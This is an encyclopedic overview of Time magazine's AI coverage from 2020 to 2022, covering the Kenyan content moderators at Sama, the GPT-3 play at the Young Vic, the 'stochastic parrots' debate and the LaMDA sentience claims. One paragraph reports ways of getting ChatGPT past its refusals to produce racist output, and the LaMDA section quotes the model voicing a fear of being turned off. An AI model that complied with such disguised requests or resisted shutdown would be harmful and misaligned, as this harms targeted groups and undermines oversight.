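# Time magazine's coverage of artificial intelligence, 2020 to November 2022

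## Time magazine and the AI of 2020 to 2022

Time is an American news magazine, founded in March 1923, that covers politics, world affairs, business, health and culture for a general readership. In the early 2020s it published a website and a print edition, and artificial intelligence was one of several technology subjects it covered. The print issue of mid-August 2022, which was on sale for three weeks, is a fair example of the magazine's mix of subjects. Its international cover was about Afghan women who had fled the Taliban, and a second cover was about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others the most. The opening pages dealt with a climate bill, subsidies for chipmakers and the price of prescription drugs. The technology newsletter that the editors advertised there, in Time's *Far from home* (2022), was "Into the Metaverse", in which the correspondent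 Andrew R. Chow wrote every two weeks about crypto and digital worlds.

### Owner and writers

Marc Benioff, a co-founder of the business-software company Salesforce, and his wife Lynne owned Time throughout these years. They bought it in September 2018 from Meredith, a publisher that had acquired Time and other Time Inc. titles only months earlier. CBS News reported in *Co-Founder Of Salesforce Buys Time Magazine For $190 Million* (2018) that the couple paid in cash and bought the magazine personally, in a deal unrelated to Salesforce. Under the announced terms, they would take no part in daily operations or journalistic decisions. Alan Murray, who oversaw the Time Inc. brands at Meredith, said in The Press Democrat's *Time magazine to be sold to Salesforce billionaire Marc Benioff* that they were not after "private-equity returns" and did not want to get involved in Time's editorial voice.

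Fortune (2018), which Meredith also owned, compared the sale to Jeff Bezos's purchase of the Washington Post in 2013 for $250 million. Both deals raise the same worry, because a man who made his money in technology now paid the reporters who covered it. The assurance that he would leave them alone came from the buyers and an executive of the seller.

Time's later coverage is better evidence than the assurance. The magazine published long, critical articles about Facebook and Google, two of the most powerful companies in Benioff's industry. These articles are only partial evidence, because neither company was his. None of the articles listed below is about Salesforce, so they don't test whether Time would be as critical of Benioff's own company.

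Billy Perrigo, a correspondent in Time's London bureau, was the magazine's most persistent writer on AI. He did not begin as a technology specialist. Fortune's author page *Billy Perrigo* lists articles from December 2017 on Cold War jazz diplomacy, a blackout at Atlanta's airport and a pay gap at an entertainment channel. In August 2022 Time still credited him as one of six reporters on The Brief, its general news section, but by then he had a distinct beat. The Orwell Foundation, which shortlisted him for its British journalism prize in 2022, says on its page *Billy Perrigo* that he wrote mostly about social media and AI, and about how technology companies were "restructuring power in the world". He was particularly interested in the effect on workers, marginalized communities and people in postcolonial states.

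The prize recognized Perrigo's reporting on content moderators, the people who remove banned material from social media. The main piece was *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (2022), an investigation of an office in Nairobi, Kenya, run by the outsourcing company Sama. In *Q&A* (2023), an interview for the Columbia Journalism Review, Perrigo recalled learning after publication that OpenAI, the San Francisco AI company, had also been a Sama client. He was still reporting on this when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The resulting article, on Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour making the chatbot less toxic, appeared in early 2023. Time's author page *Billy Perrigo* shows him still covering AI in July 2026.

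Other writers came to AI through other subjects. Alana Semuels, a senior correspondent, approached it through the labor market in *Millions of Americans Have Lost Jobs in the Pandemic* (2020), and mentioned in passing that an AI service had helped transcribe the interviews. Naina Bajekal, then an executive editor, approached it through philosophy and philanthropy in *Want to Do More Good?* (2022), the cover story on effective altruism.

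### Language models, from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Much of this coverage concerned language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This ability lets them write and converse. In training, the program receives a stretch of text, such as "The play opens on", and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might follow. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the program to raise the probability of the word or fragment that actually followed. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

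The program uses the same ability to write. A user types some opening words, called a prompt. The program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until it has produced a sentence or several pages.

Such a program learns grammar from examples of text. For decades most AI research had relied instead on rules that people wrote by hand, as Time explained in *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI’s Problems*. Machine learning, which displaced that approach in the 2010s, has computers find the patterns in large bodies of data themselves. A model therefore picks up whatever patterns its text contains, including prejudices and errors as well as good prose, and this matters for nearly everything Time printed on the subject.

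GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the best-known language model before ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it on about 570 gigabytes of text, or hundreds of billions of words, according to Time's article on a play written with the program. Most of the text came from Wikipedia and from a great many web pages that an OpenAI algorithm had rated as good enough. GPT-3 could continue almost any prompt in fluent English. In August 2021 OpenAI introduced a version that turned plain-English instructions into working computer code.

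LaMDA (short for "language model for dialogue applications") was Google's conversational language model. *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a loop in which the model produced either a reply to the user or a search query. Search results went back into the model, which could then answer or search again. LaMDA became famous in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing it for hate speech and other toxic output, said that it was sentient. Sentience is the capacity to have feelings or experiences, as distinct from the ability to talk about them. Google put Lemoine on administrative leave that month (Lodewick, 2022, *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, Fortune).

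On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, with further training in which people wrote sample answers and ranked the program's replies. ChatGPT answered questions and followed instructions, whereas GPT-3 continued a text. Anyone could try it on a web page. Perrigo told CJR that "suddenly the entire world became aware of this technology". The articles covered here were published before then, when most of Time's readers had probably never used a language model directly.

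### The people behind the systems

AI systems of this period depended on a great deal of routine human work, and Time repeatedly reported on two kinds, data labeling and content moderation. Data labelers tag text, images or video so that an AI system can learn from them. A worker might draw a box around every pedestrian in a street photograph, or mark a sentence as a threat. With enough of these examples, a program can learn to find pedestrians or threats in untagged material. Content moderators review posts and videos and remove those that break a platform's rules or the law.

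On a large platform these jobs overlap. Software scans what users post and flags what looks suspicious, and a person makes the decisions that the software cannot. Each decision can also become a label for training the next version of the software, as when a moderator marks a video as incitement. Facebook told Perrigo that it used more than 15,000 moderators around the world, most of whom worked for outside contractors.

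Sama, a California-based company that calls itself an "ethical AI" business, labeled data for clients including Google, Microsoft and Walmart. From 2019 it also moderated Facebook content for all of Sub-Saharan Africa from its Nairobi office. Its later work for OpenAI combined labeling and moderation. Workers read short passages of text and sorted them by type, such as violence or sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could keep its chatbot from producing similar text.

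When Time's Kenya investigation appeared in February 2022, it was mostly a story about a social media company and its contractor, Sama, though many people now remember it as a story about AI. AI came into it through Sama's description of itself and through the systems that flagged videos. Perrigo established the direct connection to language models a year later, so treating the first article as AI coverage involves some hindsight. That seems justified, because the contractor was the same and the tasks were so alike.

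By August 2023, it was already uncertain how long such work would need people. Perrigo told CJR that no AI tool had been able to moderate as well as a human, but that this had become "an open question" after OpenAI reported roughly human-level results with GPT-4, a later model. Automation would spare people the worst material, but he pointed out that it would also put the existing moderators out of work.

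### The main articles

The following list includes only some of what Time printed about AI between 2020 and November 2022. It has no article about LaMDA, but that doesn't mean the magazine ignored the affair.

- August 6, 2020: *Millions of Americans Have Lost Jobs in the Pandemic*, Semuels's report on employers who replaced workers with machines and software.
- 2021: *"I Sold My Soul"*, Perrigo's article on WhatsApp's content moderators and their allegations of pay discrimination, later among the pieces on the Orwell Foundation's shortlist.
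- August 2021: *An Artificial Intelligence Helped Write This Play. It May Contain Racism*, for which Time followed rehearsals with GPT-3 at London's Young Vic theater.
- January 2022: Time's *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Craft Original Jokes*, on the researchers and comedians trying to make machines funny.
- January 2022: *Why Timnit Gebru Isn't Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems*, Time's profile of a researcher who lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on language models.
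- February 14, 2022: *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, Perrigo's investigation of pay, trauma and alleged union-busting among moderators in Nairobi.
- March 3, 2022: Perrigo's *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise*, on the raise that Sama announced two weeks after the investigation.
- May 11, 2022: Perrigo's *Meta Accused Of Human Trafficking and Union-Busting in Kenya*, on a lawsuit that the former moderator Daniel Motaung brought against Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta.
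- July 2022: Perrigo's *Human Rights Groups Call on Facebook to Drop ‘Racist’ Attempt*, on an open letter against the gag order that Meta sought to impose on Motaung.
- August 10, 2022: *Want to Do More Good?*, Bajekal's cover story on effective altruism, with advanced AI among the dangers that concern the movement.

Three views of AI recur in these articles. The first is that AI depends on exploiting people and entrenches the powerful. The second is that a language model imitates its training text without understanding it. The third is that advanced AI may endanger humanity's future.

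These are mostly the views of people Time interviewed or quoted, and the magazine did not adopt them as a common editorial line. The first has by far the most reporting behind it, including documents, payslips and named witnesses. The second comes chiefly from researchers, including Gebru, and concerns language models themselves, regardless of who makes or owns them. The third comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, the subject of Bajekal's cover story. Time filed Bajekal's piece under Ideas and marked it as opinion, while the Kenya investigation and the automation report ran as news in the Business section.

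## The investigation of Facebook's moderators in Kenya

*Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, published on February 14, 2022, is the best-documented of Time's articles on the people behind these systems. It described an office in Nairobi where nearly 200 people from across Africa watched videos of murders, rapes, suicides and child sexual abuse, and decided what Facebook should remove. Together they spoke at least 11 African languages. Perrigo reported that some took home as little as $1.50 an hour, making them among Facebook's lowest-paid moderators anywhere in the world.

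Perrigo interviewed more than a dozen current and former Sama employees and drew on hundreds of pages of emails, payslips and contracts. Most of the employees stayed anonymous because they feared legal consequences. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, gave some of them legal and psychological help and announced this the same day in *TIME's revelations on Facebook content moderation made possible by whistleblower support* (2022). Foxglove, a London legal charity quoted in the article, was already preparing a case against Sama.

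Several people behind the story had a stake in how readers received it, which is a reason to trust the documents more than the testimony. Time saw payslips, a contract, performance reviews and Facebook's guidelines on reviewing videos. There is less evidence of trauma. Perrigo knew of at least two moderators who had resigned after being diagnosed with a mental illness, and many others described trauma but could not afford a diagnosis. About a dozen interviews cannot show how common such injuries were among 200 people.

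### The attempted strike of 2019

Daniel Motaung, a 27-year-old graduate from South Africa, answered an online advertisement for Zulu speakers in early 2019. He thought the job meant removing false information. He said Sama did not tell him what he would be watching until he had moved to Kenya and signed a nondisclosure agreement. Two moderators from other countries said they had applied to be "call center agents".

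That July, Motaung and his colleagues started a WhatsApp group, which soon had more than 100 members. They complained about low pay, trauma and compulsory night shifts, and the Kenyans objected to earning about 30% less than the foreigners. Motaung drafted a petition that asked Sama, among other things, to double everyone's pay. The moderators would strike if management did not engage with the demands within seven days. He reasoned that Sama could easily replace one moderator but could not replace all of them within a month, and that Facebook would want to know why nobody was checking its African content.

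The group presented the petition on July 30. Two executives joined the meeting by video from San Francisco, rejected the demands and flew to Nairobi within days. Sama suspended Motaung. Three participants told Time that one of the executives met them individually and made them choose between leaving the group and losing their jobs. Many people withdrew their signatures. On August 20 Sama fired Motaung, who says he was then drafting the papers to register a union. He lost his work permit and had three weeks to leave the country.

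Sama responded that there "never was a strike or labor action" and that its executives had come to hear people's concerns in person. There was indeed no strike, but Time had not reported one. Foxglove's *Sama's response to TIME's exposé on Facebook moderators* (2022) pointed out that the article described a strike threat that ended before the deadline. However, a signed petition with a strike deadline does seem to count as labor action.

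Sama also accused Motaung of bullying and coercing colleagues into signing. He called this ridiculous, and the article does not settle the dispute. But Sama's dismissal letter also said that Motaung had disrupted the business and put its relationship with Facebook at "great risk", as any credible strike threat would. Kenyan law protects employees from dismissal over past, present or anticipated union membership, and the constitution gives every worker the right to strike. The letter is probably the most damaging evidence against Sama in the article, because the company wrote it.

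### The right wage for comparison

The payslips showed that foreign moderators earned around 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($528) a month before tax, including a relocation bonus. Perrigo calculated that they took home about $2.20 an hour, based on a 45-hour week. Kenyans, who didn't get the bonus, took home about $1.46.

Sama disputed the hours, saying it capped the week at 37.4, which would make the same pay about $1.76 an hour for Kenyans and $2.65 for foreigners. Moderators told Time that the cap covered only the hours they spent logged in to Facebook's system, and that the full week was 40 hours, or 45 with breaks. Perrigo's hourly figures therefore include some break time, but leaving it out raises the Kenyan figure only to $1.64. In 2019, managers had also told staff by email to be on duty for the full 45 hours, excluding breaks.

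Sama (2022) said that its moderators earned three times the Kenyan minimum wage and twice the living wage. Leila Janah, the company's late founder, told the BBC in 2018 that it was critical not to pay wages that "would distort local labor markets". This argument is serious because an outside employer that pays several times the going rate may pull skilled people out of other work, and one that has to pay American wages may not come at all.

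Independent research supports part of Sama's case. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, ran a randomized trial in which some applicants received training, some received training and a referral for a job at Sama, and a control group received neither. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary of the trial, average salaries at Sama's delivery center were 2.5 times the formal minimum wage, and workers also got health care, a pension and meal subsidies. (Perrigo wrote that the figure of 2.5 already included benefits, which makes the pay look a little worse.)

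A trial like this can show whether a referral to Sama makes young people in Nairobi better off. It did not cover moderators or how violent videos affect them. Yet when Sama replied to an article about moderators, it said that MIT, where the researchers worked, had validated its "impact model".

The moderators had found that people in other countries earned far more for the same work, and this was their main complaint. Outsourced Facebook moderators in the United States typically started at $18 an hour, about 12 times what the Kenyans took home, though the American figure seems to be before tax and the ratio ignores the cost of living. Local wages are the right comparison if the accusation is that Sama paid badly by Nairobi standards, and Sama has a good answer to that accusation.

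They also wanted pay that accounted for lasting trauma, which a multiple of the minimum wage doesn't measure. Facebook had already paid $52 million in 2020, after a lawsuit, to fund mental health treatment for some of its American moderators. Janah's argument also fits moderation less well than other outsourced work. Sama recruited many moderators from abroad for their languages, so Kenyan wages were not their only alternative.

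On March 1, 2022, two weeks after Time published its investigation, Sama told its Facebook moderators that each would get another 20,000 shillings ($176) a month, a raise of about a third for the foreigners and about half for the Kenyans. The lowest-paid would now take home around $2.20 an hour, what the foreigners had earned before. A human resources director told the staff that the raise was not a result of the article and that "this conversation was still going to happen". The article very likely affected the timing, though Sama may well have been discussing pay already, given how many moderators were leaving. Six Ethiopians had resigned in a single week in January. Motaung welcomed the raise but called it too low.

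An employee of Meta, Facebook's parent company, posted the article to the staff forum on the day it appeared. Responding to Meta's statement that it regularly audited contractors, another employee wrote that Meta had either not audited Sama, audited it and accepted the findings, or audited it and missed the problems. Time asked Meta for the audits and got no reply.

### Fifty seconds an item

A moderator whom Perrigo calls by the pseudonym Idris said that a clock started when an item appeared on the screen, and that Sama expected an average handling time of about 50 seconds per item. The target could rise to 70 seconds or fall to 36, depending more on workload and staffing than on the difficulty of the decisions. A slow moderator risked a reprimand, then removal from the Facebook project for retraining and, Idris believed, dismissal.

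Moderators also had to make the correct decision at least 84% of the time. A senior reviewer checked some of their decisions, and a moderator's score fell if the reviewer disagreed about whether to remove an item or why. Facebook's software could blur images or show them in black and white, but one moderator did not use these options because they made mistakes more likely.

Ellen Silver, Facebook's vice president of operations, had publicly denied in 2018 that its moderators had quotas, writing that reviewers "aren't required to evaluate any set number of posts". When Time put its findings to Meta, a spokesperson said the company asked contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they needed. Sama did not answer questions about its targets.

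Whether the target amounts to a quota depends partly on how many items a day it implies. Employees said they were expected to spend around eight hours a day logged in. At 50 seconds per item, that is about 576 items a day. At 36 seconds it is about 800, and at 70 seconds about 411. Because the target is an average, a moderator could spend ten minutes on a hard case and make up the time on easy ones.

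Silver may have been strictly right, since no document in the article sets a number of posts. But an employer that fixes both the hours and the average time per item has also fixed the number. Meta's other claim, that reviewers can take the time they need, fits the evidence much less well. Meta's best remaining defense is that Sama set the target. Idris agreed that the pressure came from Sama's managers, but said they always gave Facebook's expectations as the reason.

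Facebook's guidelines also told moderators to watch only the first 15 seconds of a video before approving it if the title, transcript, top comments and thumbnail looked innocent and neither users nor Facebook's AI systems had flagged a particular point in it. Perrigo suggested that this might explain why incitement stayed online during Ethiopia's civil war. In one two-hour video, a man speaking Amharic called anyone married to a Tigrayan or an Oromo a traitor. An Ethiopian group told Time in March 2021 that it had reported the video, and Facebook took at least three more months to remove it.

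That explanation is plausible, but the article does not show that a moderator approved this video after 15 seconds. Understaffing or a slow response to reports could have had the same result. A separate Kenyan case concerns Facebook's algorithms, which the petitioners say amplified hatred during the war. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the case was due back in the High Court on November 12, 2026.

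Time amended the article on February 15, the day after publication. It added a correction saying that Sama had offered its staff optional COVID-19 vaccines before they returned to the office, and that the furniture costs in the story applied only to people who wanted something other than the basic home-working set. In an update, Meta denied that it was exporting trauma to developing countries. It said it had more than 20 sites, including in Germany, Spain, Ireland and the United States, and needed native speakers who understood local culture. Meta also asked Time to clarify that the video rule was meant to save time on long videos that seemed to break no policies. Time did not change its reporting on pay, targets or Motaung's dismissal.

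### Meta's role as employer

Officially, Sama employed the moderators. Facebook supplied the software they worked in, and its staff came from Dublin every few months to train them. Five moderators said Sama's managers told them not to discuss their pay during these visits. In 2020, Jason White, a quality analyst, emailed a Facebook employee about his pay, and Sama then charged him with unauthorized contact, which his contract prohibited. White says Sama fired him that summer.

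Motaung sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi on May 10, 2022. He alleged forced labor, human trafficking through misleading job advertisements, and union-busting. He asked for compensation for current and former staff, the same pay scale and health care as Meta's own employees, and an independent human rights audit. Sama called the allegations inaccurate. Meta's lawyers said the company "was not and has never been his employer", and later that a Kenyan court could not try a company that was not registered in Kenya. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, Motaung's lawyers planned to argue that Sama was Meta's agent because Sama's staff used Facebook's systems and Meta's software tracked their productivity.

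JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) reports that in February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to strike out the claim against Meta because he considered doing so premature.

By then Sama was leaving content moderation. It announced in January 2023 that it would cut about 200 jobs, or 3% of its staff, to streamline its operations, Context reported. Meta gave the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg company. The dismissed moderators went to court that March. According to a Business and Human Rights Resource Centre summary of the case, they said they had been laid off to punish them for organizing and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. The number of plaintiffs grew from 43 to more than 180.

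This second case produced the strongest ruling against Meta so far. In June 2023 a judge held in an interim decision that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed content in Facebook's proprietary software, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws. Foxglove (2023), which supports the plaintiffs, reported that the judge also ordered Facebook and Sama to keep the moderators' jobs in place and pay them until the full hearing. The interim decision doesn't settle who the employer was, because the court had not yet heard all the evidence.

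The case has moved slowly since then. Settlement talks under a former chief justice collapsed in October 2023. That December the judge said the case would get priority unless the two sides settled, DW reported. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Kenyan courts could hear both cases. By then the moderators in the second case were seeking $1.6 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Meta applied to suspend the proceedings so that it could go to the Supreme Court, and a judge called the application "misconceived", Mwananchi reported.

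In February 2026 the labor court postponed its rulings again. Naftali Wambalo, one of the petitioners, called the delay a "profound failure of the judicial promise" in Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). On April 22 the court moved both cases toward a hearing. It refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition and summoned a Meta director for cross-examination, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The director had filed an affidavit for Meta that the moderators say misleadingly denies any role for Meta in hiring or firing them, so the cross-examination should directly address who employed them.

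That was a procedural ruling, and the court had yet to set a hearing date. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports similar accusations against the two companies in a newer suit. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) still described Meta's responsibility as an open question on November 17, 2026, when a Kenyan rights group was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. More than four years after Motaung sued, the courts have ruled that Meta can stand trial in Kenya, but they have not decided whether his allegations are true.

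### The connection to AI

Little of the February 2022 article is about AI, and Perrigo did not report that the moderators' decisions trained any system.

Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data and train its AI, and Sama took on around 1,500 people for that work, Criddle and Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times. Moderation came later and employed far fewer people. After Sama stopped moderating content, it kept labeling data for Meta. In April 2026 it lost a Meta contract and announced that 1,108 people in Nairobi would lose their jobs, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The previous December, Fairwork (2025), an Oxford project that rates employers, had given Sama 3 out of 10. Fairwork credited Sama with 22 changes or commitments, including salary increases, but still found gaps on the living wage and collective representation.

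Sama already had a closer link to language models when the article came out, though Perrigo did not yet know of it. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text to label, according to extracts from his January 2023 report published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2023). Many of the passages described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in detail. The lowest-paid labelers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, according to the summary in BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). This was slightly less than the Kenyan moderators had earned before their raise.

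Sama ended all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Perrigo's 2023 report gave two explanations. Sama said that OpenAI had asked it to collect images for a separate project, then sent instructions that included illegal categories, to which its staff in East Africa objected. But four employees said they had been told that Time's investigation of the Facebook work prompted the decision, and three days after the article appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the OpenAI work would wind down. The two explanations are compatible, since a company under scrutiny for one traumatic contract had good reason to drop another, especially one that now involved illegal images. The article probably helped end the contract, but the evidence doesn't show whether Sama would have canceled without it.

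## How Time described GPT-3 and LaMDA

Six months before his Nairobi investigation, Perrigo wrote about *AI*, a play in rehearsal at the Young Vic theater in London. The theater billed it as the first play written and performed live with an artificial intelligence. For three nights in August 2021, the director Jennifer Tang and the writers Chinonyrem Odimba and Nina Segal were to type prompts into GPT-3 on stage, and actors would perform its responses without having seen them before.

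Time published the article before opening night, so it covers only the rehearsals. When the team asked for a bedroom scene between a man and a woman, GPT-3 produced a script in which the man kept asking "Is this OK?" and the woman replied yes or no, apparently at random. Segal said the script could be called a failure. But the actors made it into a tense scene about two people negotiating, and Segal found that more exciting than a competent script.

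GPT-3 also repeatedly cast Waleed Akhtar, a Middle Eastern actor, as a terrorist, a rapist, or a man with a backpack full of explosives. "It's really explicit," Tang told Perrigo. "And it keeps coming up." The article has no count of how often this happened and no comparison with the parts GPT-3 gave the rest of the cast, but chance seems an unlikely explanation for something the team came to expect.

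Perrigo added a harsher example from September 2020. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at University College Dublin, had asked GPT-3 when it was justified for a Black woman to kill herself. The output described Black people as a plague and a Black woman's life as unimportant. Birhane's question assumed that such a suicide could be justified, and a program that continues text tends to build on the premise it is given. The reply shows that OpenAI had released a program that could write such things, but not how often it did.

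Birhane blamed the training data. Internet text is cheap and plentiful, but companies often consider it too expensive to thoroughly check a collection as large as GPT-3's 570 gigabytes.

### The "parrots" argument

Daniel Leufer, of the digital rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that GPT-3 was at its core a "very fancy autocomplete". Birhane expressed this view more fully, as did *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues that led to Gebru's departure from Google. "Stochastic" means governed by chance.

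The argument starts from the premise that a model has learned which words tend to follow which others but has never encountered the things those words refer to. Its output therefore comes from recombining its training text, or as Birhane put it, "patching parts of the input data together".

People are used to fluent language coming from someone who means something by it, so they look for an intention behind a model's sentences too. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues wrote that humans "impute meaning where there is none". In the bedroom scene, for example, the actors supplied the drama. Segal knew this, but still began to talk about what would be "fair to the AI" before stopping to point out that it didn't care whether it failed.

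Finally, models trained on biased text produce biased output. The paper argued that text scraped from the web overrepresents white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views, so collecting more of it does not fix the problem. Bias makes it more dangerous to mistake a model's text for a considered opinion, because readers may also take its prejudices for considered opinions. Google later objected that the paper ignored safeguards the company's teams had built against bias.

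Odimba explained the casting slightly differently, saying that it "mirrors our society". If the paper was right about the web, GPT-3's scripts made society look somewhat worse than it was.

Time's two articles on the subject conflated the claim that language models are biased with the claim that they repeat text without understanding it. Its profile of Gebru in January 2022 said that language models were good at repeating combinations of words and that "this meant they were especially susceptible to bias". But people pick up prejudices from text they understand, so evidence that a model understands its training text would not show that it is unbiased, nor does evidence of bias show that it merely repeats.

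### Jokes as a test of understanding

That same month, Time's article on AI and comedy treated humor as a harder test than fluent prose. Time argued that knowing what makes a person laugh means knowing how that person thinks and sees the world. Thomas Winters, a doctoral student in Belgium, used a joke to explain the difficulty. Two fish are in a tank, and one tells the other to man the guns. The listener pictures an aquarium and then has to switch to an armored vehicle. Winters was illustrating the theory that a joke is funny to the extent that its punch line departs from what the listener unconsciously expected.

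Jokes have patterns that software can use, even if a program that picks likely words would seem ill-suited to writing them. Joe Toplyn, a former writer for David Letterman and Jay Leno, had turned some of these patterns into a system called Witscript, which learned from television monologue jokes. It finds the keywords in a user's sentence and builds a punch line on them. Piotr Mirowski, who founded an improv troupe that performs with an AI, doubted that anyone could build AI comedy that relied on understanding people's emotions or the context. He wanted the program to supply odd lines and the performers to make sense of them, much as the Young Vic's actors did.

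The best evidence in the article was a 2019 experiment with pairs of friends, partners and relatives. Each person saw how the other had responded to a few jokes and guessed which other jokes that person would find funny. Computers given the same information guessed better. In a second experiment, people liked the jokes a computer picked for them less if they thought a machine had picked them.

In 2019, computers beat people's own friends at predicting what those people would find funny. Few people would conclude that the computers got the jokes. It is more natural to say that a program can predict laughter without understanding why anything is funny. If so, success at jokes was never much of a test of understanding, and the same goes for plays.

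### Whether prediction can produce real ability

Perrigo wrote that experts disagreed about whether GPT-3's writing meant anything, but he cited only skeptical researchers, although the opposing case was easy to find in 2022. For example, Murati (2022), then an OpenAI executive, pointed out that GPT-3 could translate, classify information and write computer code, though its developers had built it only to predict the next word.

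A program can learn to complete "The capital of Kenya is" by memorizing the answer, but it cannot memorize the sum of every pair of six-digit numbers, because there are hundreds of billions of pairs. The most reliable way to predict those sums is to use a method of addition. Training reinforces whatever improves the predictions, so it can produce methods as well as memorized answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model has learned such a method, and calling the model "autocomplete" doesn't answer that question.

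In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), Agüera y Arcas, a senior AI researcher at Google, argued that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". Much of the disagreement is over whether understanding is something that tests can detect. If it is, a model that passes enough tests understands. Skeptics who think understanding requires contact with the world, or an inner grasp of meaning that behavior can't reveal, won't be persuaded by any test result.

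Birhane told Perrigo that large language models "do not create or understand", and the claim that they do not create is the easier one to check. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that anyone can verify the counterexample very quickly, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

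No training text contained these answers, because nobody had known them. The models may have only recombined techniques from published mathematics, but mathematicians do this too, and it is no longer much of a criticism if recombination can settle a problem that had been open for 80 years.

"Do not create" has turned out to be wrong as a general statement about language models, though it is more accurate as a description of GPT-3 in 2021. Later models are far more capable, and their developers trained them in ways that GPT-3's did not, including on problems with answers that a computer can check. The results are less relevant to "understand". They make it harder to deny that these models understand mathematics in Agüera y Arcas's sense, but they have no bearing if understanding is defined so that no test could demonstrate it.

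Perrigo quoted forecasts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in March 2021. Altman predicted that "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and that within a decade they would do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions. He expected new scientific discoveries to come "in the decades after that".

Chatbots were reading contracts and answering medical questions well before March 2026, though not always reliably. Most readers in 2021 probably took Altman's predictions for salesmanship, and he certainly had something to sell, but his error was to expect too little. If mathematics counts as science, the discoveries arrived at least five years early, before programs had generally taken over assembly-line work. Whether the programs "can think" is again a dispute about definitions.

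### Whether the bias went away

Birhane's other claim has proved more accurate. She told Perrigo that a model trained on internet text would always absorb widely held stereotypes "unless you actively work against it". OpenAI then worked against them by training ChatGPT on human feedback. Partly because of the Kenyan labelers' work, the chatbot refused many requests that GPT-3 would have fulfilled.

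In December 2022, days after the release, Perrigo gave examples of how to get around this (TIME, 2022). Asked for a rap about how to recognize a good scientist by race and gender, ChatGPT wrote that women and scientists of color were "not worth your time or attention". Asked for code that decided whom to imprison based on race and gender, it wrote a script that jailed only African American men. These requests all but called for a prejudiced answer, so they are weaker evidence than the casting at the Young Vic, where nobody had asked for a terrorist. Still, they suggest that training had hidden some of what the model had learned without removing it.

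Later research points the same way. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that developers had trained to avoid open prejudice. The study had the models match words with social groups and make small decisions about imaginary people, rather than give opinions about the groups. It found stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, including an association between race and criminality. Developers have replaced those models since, and the newer ones may do better, but the study suggests that a chatbot that gives polite answers may still treat people unequally when it sorts their job applications.

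### Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine's claim about LaMDA was about feeling, and neither mathematical ability nor bias shows whether a model feels anything. A search found no Time article from June or July 2022 on the affair.

Lemoine made the claim public on June 11, 2022, through the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022). He based it on conversations with LaMDA. Scientific American's *Google Engineer Claims AI Chatbot Is Sentient* reports that in an interview he and a colleague held with LaMDA that March, the program produced the sentence "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person", followed by statements that it was aware of its existence and felt happy or sad at times. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that it described a fear of being turned off in one of nine conversations that Lemoine transcribed.

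He told the Aventine podcast that his confidence had grown as he learned more, without a sudden revelation. Talking to LaMDA about whether it was sentient changed his mind most, because he thought it showed more self-awareness than most people he knew.

Lemoine (2022) disclosed in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that he had combined several sessions into one interview and edited some of the questions, but none of LaMDA's replies. LaMDA's famous statement that it was a person came after Lemoine said he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. The Conversation's *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?* reproduces this exchange. A program that continues text plausibly will tend to agree with such a question whether or not it has feelings, and Google had also tuned LaMDA to give replies that people rated as interesting. At the start of the interview, LaMDA had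 introduced itself as a friendly and helpful "automatic language model".

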